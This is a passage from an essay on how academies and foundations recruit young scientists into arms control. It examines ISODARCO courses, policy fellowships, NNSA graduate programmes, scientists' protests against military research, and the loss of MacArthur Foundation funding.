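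Lecturers receive no fee and stay for the whole course. Each speaks for 45 minutes and takes questions for 45 more, and nobody may attribute the remarks. Roberta Mulas, a doctoral student, recalled getting generous feedback on her research at dinner and on the ski slopes, not in the formal sessions. The school emphasises the technical side of weapons and takes no political positions, which is close to what the advocate of limited questions wanted. But it also admits peace activists who want to learn more about the subject, so students do not have to choose between technical work and activism.

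By October 2023, 2,333 people had attended 60 ISODARCO courses a total of 4,119 times (ISODARCO 2023). They averaged nearly 1.8 courses each, so a fair number must have come back. It is much harder to tell whether the school changed anyone's career. Foradori and Giacomello quote former students who went on to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Italian foreign ministry's disarmament division, but they do not follow the other students or compare attendees with similar people who never attended. They also helped to edit the school's anniversary book, so they are not detached observers.

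The school's influence is clearer in China, where it began running seminars in 1988. Evan Medeiros, a specialist on Chinese strategy, concluded that the seminars gave Chinese experts their first substantial exposure to foreign arms control specialists. For several years, Chinese natural scientists and political scientists had no other chance to discuss such subjects openly with each other and with western colleagues. Unlike a student in Boston, who could have taken another course, some of them would probably have learned much less without the school.

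Since 2005, lack of money has limited the school to one regular course a year. The topics have changed, and IRPA's *63rd Course of the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts* announced a programme on military AI and cyber conflict in Volterra in August 2025. In an email advertising the course, *Peace and Stability in the Age of Militarized AI and Cyber-conflicts*, Latella, one of the organisers, told colleagues that there were still free places and rather few Italians. One email is weak evidence, but the course evidently had not filled by then, despite its fashionable subject.

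ISODARCO is also the Italian branch of Pugwash. Elsewhere, Student and Young Pugwash groups introduce students to the same questions.

### A year in the field

The American Physical Society has taken a more political approach. In 2020 it set up the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction, which sends weapons experts to speak at physics departments and invites the audience to join. Its fellowship for graduate students and early-career researchers openly aims to produce "informed advocates". By 2023 fellows could write a policy memo with a senior expert, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *2023 Next-Generation Fellowship*.

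Other programmes place recruits in organisations that work on security. The Scoville Fellowship's *Meet our Fellows* lists young people at think tanks and campaign groups. Toki's *Training the Next Generation* (2026) describes how undergraduates at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California each carry out a research project with a mentor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship* shows that the council chose nobody in 2021–22 and one person in each of the next two years. The latest Stanton fellows came from Asian studies and political science, so filling every place may do little to increase the supply of physicists.

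The US government recruits young scientists for nuclear weapons work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, supports doctoral students in fields its laboratories need. The Krell Institute's *Four Ph.D. Students Named DOE National Nuclear Security Administration Fellows* describes one of the NNSA's fellowships, and the institute's *DOE NNSA Welcomes Four New Graduate Fellows Supporting Stockpile Science* describes another.

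| Programme | Intake | What recruits get |
|---|---|---|
| ISODARCO | About 80 in a typical course | About a week of lectures and discussion |
| Physicists' coalition | Up to 4 in 2020–21 | A year of training in policy and advocacy |
| Scoville | 6 in 2025 | A placement at a think tank or campaign group |
| James Martin Center | 10 undergraduates in summer 2026 | A research project with a mentor |
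| Stanton, at the Council on Foreign Relations | 2 in 2024–25 | Time for research at a think tank |
| NNSA stewardship science | 4 in 2026 | Support for a doctorate |
| NNSA laboratory residency | 4 in 2026 | Two 12-week stays at weapons laboratories or sites |

Some programmes for the "next generation" mainly help people already in the field. Ploughshares expects its fellows to use what they learn in their day-to-day work, according to its *2026 Nuclear Futures Fellows Application Guidelines* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* describes people who brief senior generals and have led programmes to modernise nuclear weapons. Such training may keep good people in the field, but it is little evidence of whether the work attracts newcomers.

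### Protest and its costs

Some scientists refuse military work altogether. In March 1969, students and professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped research for a day to protest the military use of science. Opposition to military research led some of the protesters into arms control. The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of the protest, and one of its founders, Kurt Gottfried, later wrote the draft treaty on space weapons with Richard Garwin. The Union hosted a Scoville fellow in 2025.

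Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026) make a similar protest today. About 50 researchers, mostly in Europe, signed their manifesto, which rejects military uses of their work and military funding for research. They want a public database of university projects funded by defence agencies. But they believe that peace depends on treaties and cooperation, so some of them might be willing to work on verification if a defence ministry were not paying for it. An academy that wants such recruits may need to consider who funds the work as well as what it is about.

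The manifesto does not give the signatories' ages, and at least one, the physicist Carlo Rovelli, is well established. Its 50 signatures also cannot show how common this view is among young physicists. The signatories admit that many researchers have little choice about who funds them, which suggests that others may share their objections but accept the funding.

Speaking to the public can also hurt a scientific career. In 1992 the US academy's members declined to elect Carl Sagan, an astronomer who had presented a famous television series and warned about nuclear winter. Many people blamed his popularity, although others thought his research was not strong enough. Two years later the academy gave him a medal for his public work. Sagan was already a famous professor, so the rejection did him little harm, but a young researcher might reasonably have taken it as a warning.

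Thürmer and his colleagues found that people rated activist scientists as slightly less competent, but the raters were members of the public, not the professors who decide on appointments. Quiet advice can also hurt a scientist's career, because universities hire mainly on published research, and a classified report or a confidential conversation in Moscow adds nothing to a list of publications. This matters much less for senior academy members than for someone on a two-year contract.

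### When the funders leave

Outside government, careers in this field depend heavily on a few foundations. Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people like him could not have made a profession of arms control without the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. He was responding to MacArthur's decision to leave the field. Estimates of MacArthur's share of private funding range from about a third to nearly half.

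MacArthur had adopted a policy of time-limited "big bets" and decided after a midpoint review to stop funding nuclear security, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Its final grants included $2.7 million for four organisations to bring more women and people from minorities into a field that it was about to stop funding, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*. Toma (2022) expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new donors. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* found that by early 2024, grantees thought nuclear security was suffering more than the other fields MacArthur was leaving.

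Other donors have replaced some of the money. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which calls itself the largest remaining private funder, has given more than $160 million over four decades, or about $4 million a year. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced support for twenty organisations, partly to train new experts. Carnegie also leads a group of funders that started with $10.2 million for two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

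That group's first call drew nearly 500 applications. The group awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the $68 million requested in promising proposals, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. If every grant was at least $500,000, the minimum that Axios thought likely, no more than ten applicants succeeded. Many of the applicants were presumably established organisations, so the figures do not measure students' interest. But they suggest that the field has more people with plans than it can afford to employ.

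### What would draw recruits?

Foradori and Giacomello report that older experts increasingly complain that there are few younger ones to replace them. A shortage of money could explain this. A student who sees no jobs in the field will train for something else, and when an expert retires, nobody is ready to take over. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists trained personnel and professional relationships among the losses, along with an agency.

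William Potter, who directs the James Martin Center, argued in 2001 that money alone would not solve the problem and that the field needed a sustained educational effort. He is right that money cannot produce experienced inspectors at short notice. But teaching more students will not help much if they cannot find work afterwards, and a one-year fellowship is a weak reason to give up a research career.

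Public engagement may still matter a lot, because the field needs so few people. About 750,000 people demonstrated for disarmament in New York in June 1982, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* (2026). If one in 10,000 of them had become a specialist, that would have been 75 people, as many as the physicists' coalition could train in almost 19 years at four a year. The essay recommends appealing to young people's hopes more than their fears, but its advice is about winning public support, and sharing a video about disarmament takes far less commitment than spending years studying seismology.

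The government's programmes offer both technical work and a likely employer, so their results cannot show which attracts students. NNSA calls its academic programmes a "pipeline of talent", and the stewardship fellowship has had 111 fellows in its first 21 classes, or about five a year. In PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) Graduate Fellowship Program* (2026), a fellow in another of the agency's programmes credits the experience with "solidifying my commitment to the national security mission". The praise may be sincere, but this fellow had already chosen to apply.

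The evidence on all these programmes consists mainly of intake figures, lists of fellows and testimonials. A better test would compare fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of the fellows and 30% of the others were working in the field five years later, researchers would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A programme with four fellows a year would take ten years to reach that number, unless its records were pooled with those of other programmes. To learn what attracts applicants, an academy could send physics departments different versions of an advertisement. One might stress the technical problem, another the chance to inform the public, and a third a guaranteed post for several years.

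Until someone does this, secure jobs seem the most promising attraction, mainly because the others matter little to a scientist who cannot afford to stay. If weapons laboratories offer the only dependable careers, however, academies will still find people who understand warheads, but fewer of the independent experts that CISAC wanted.
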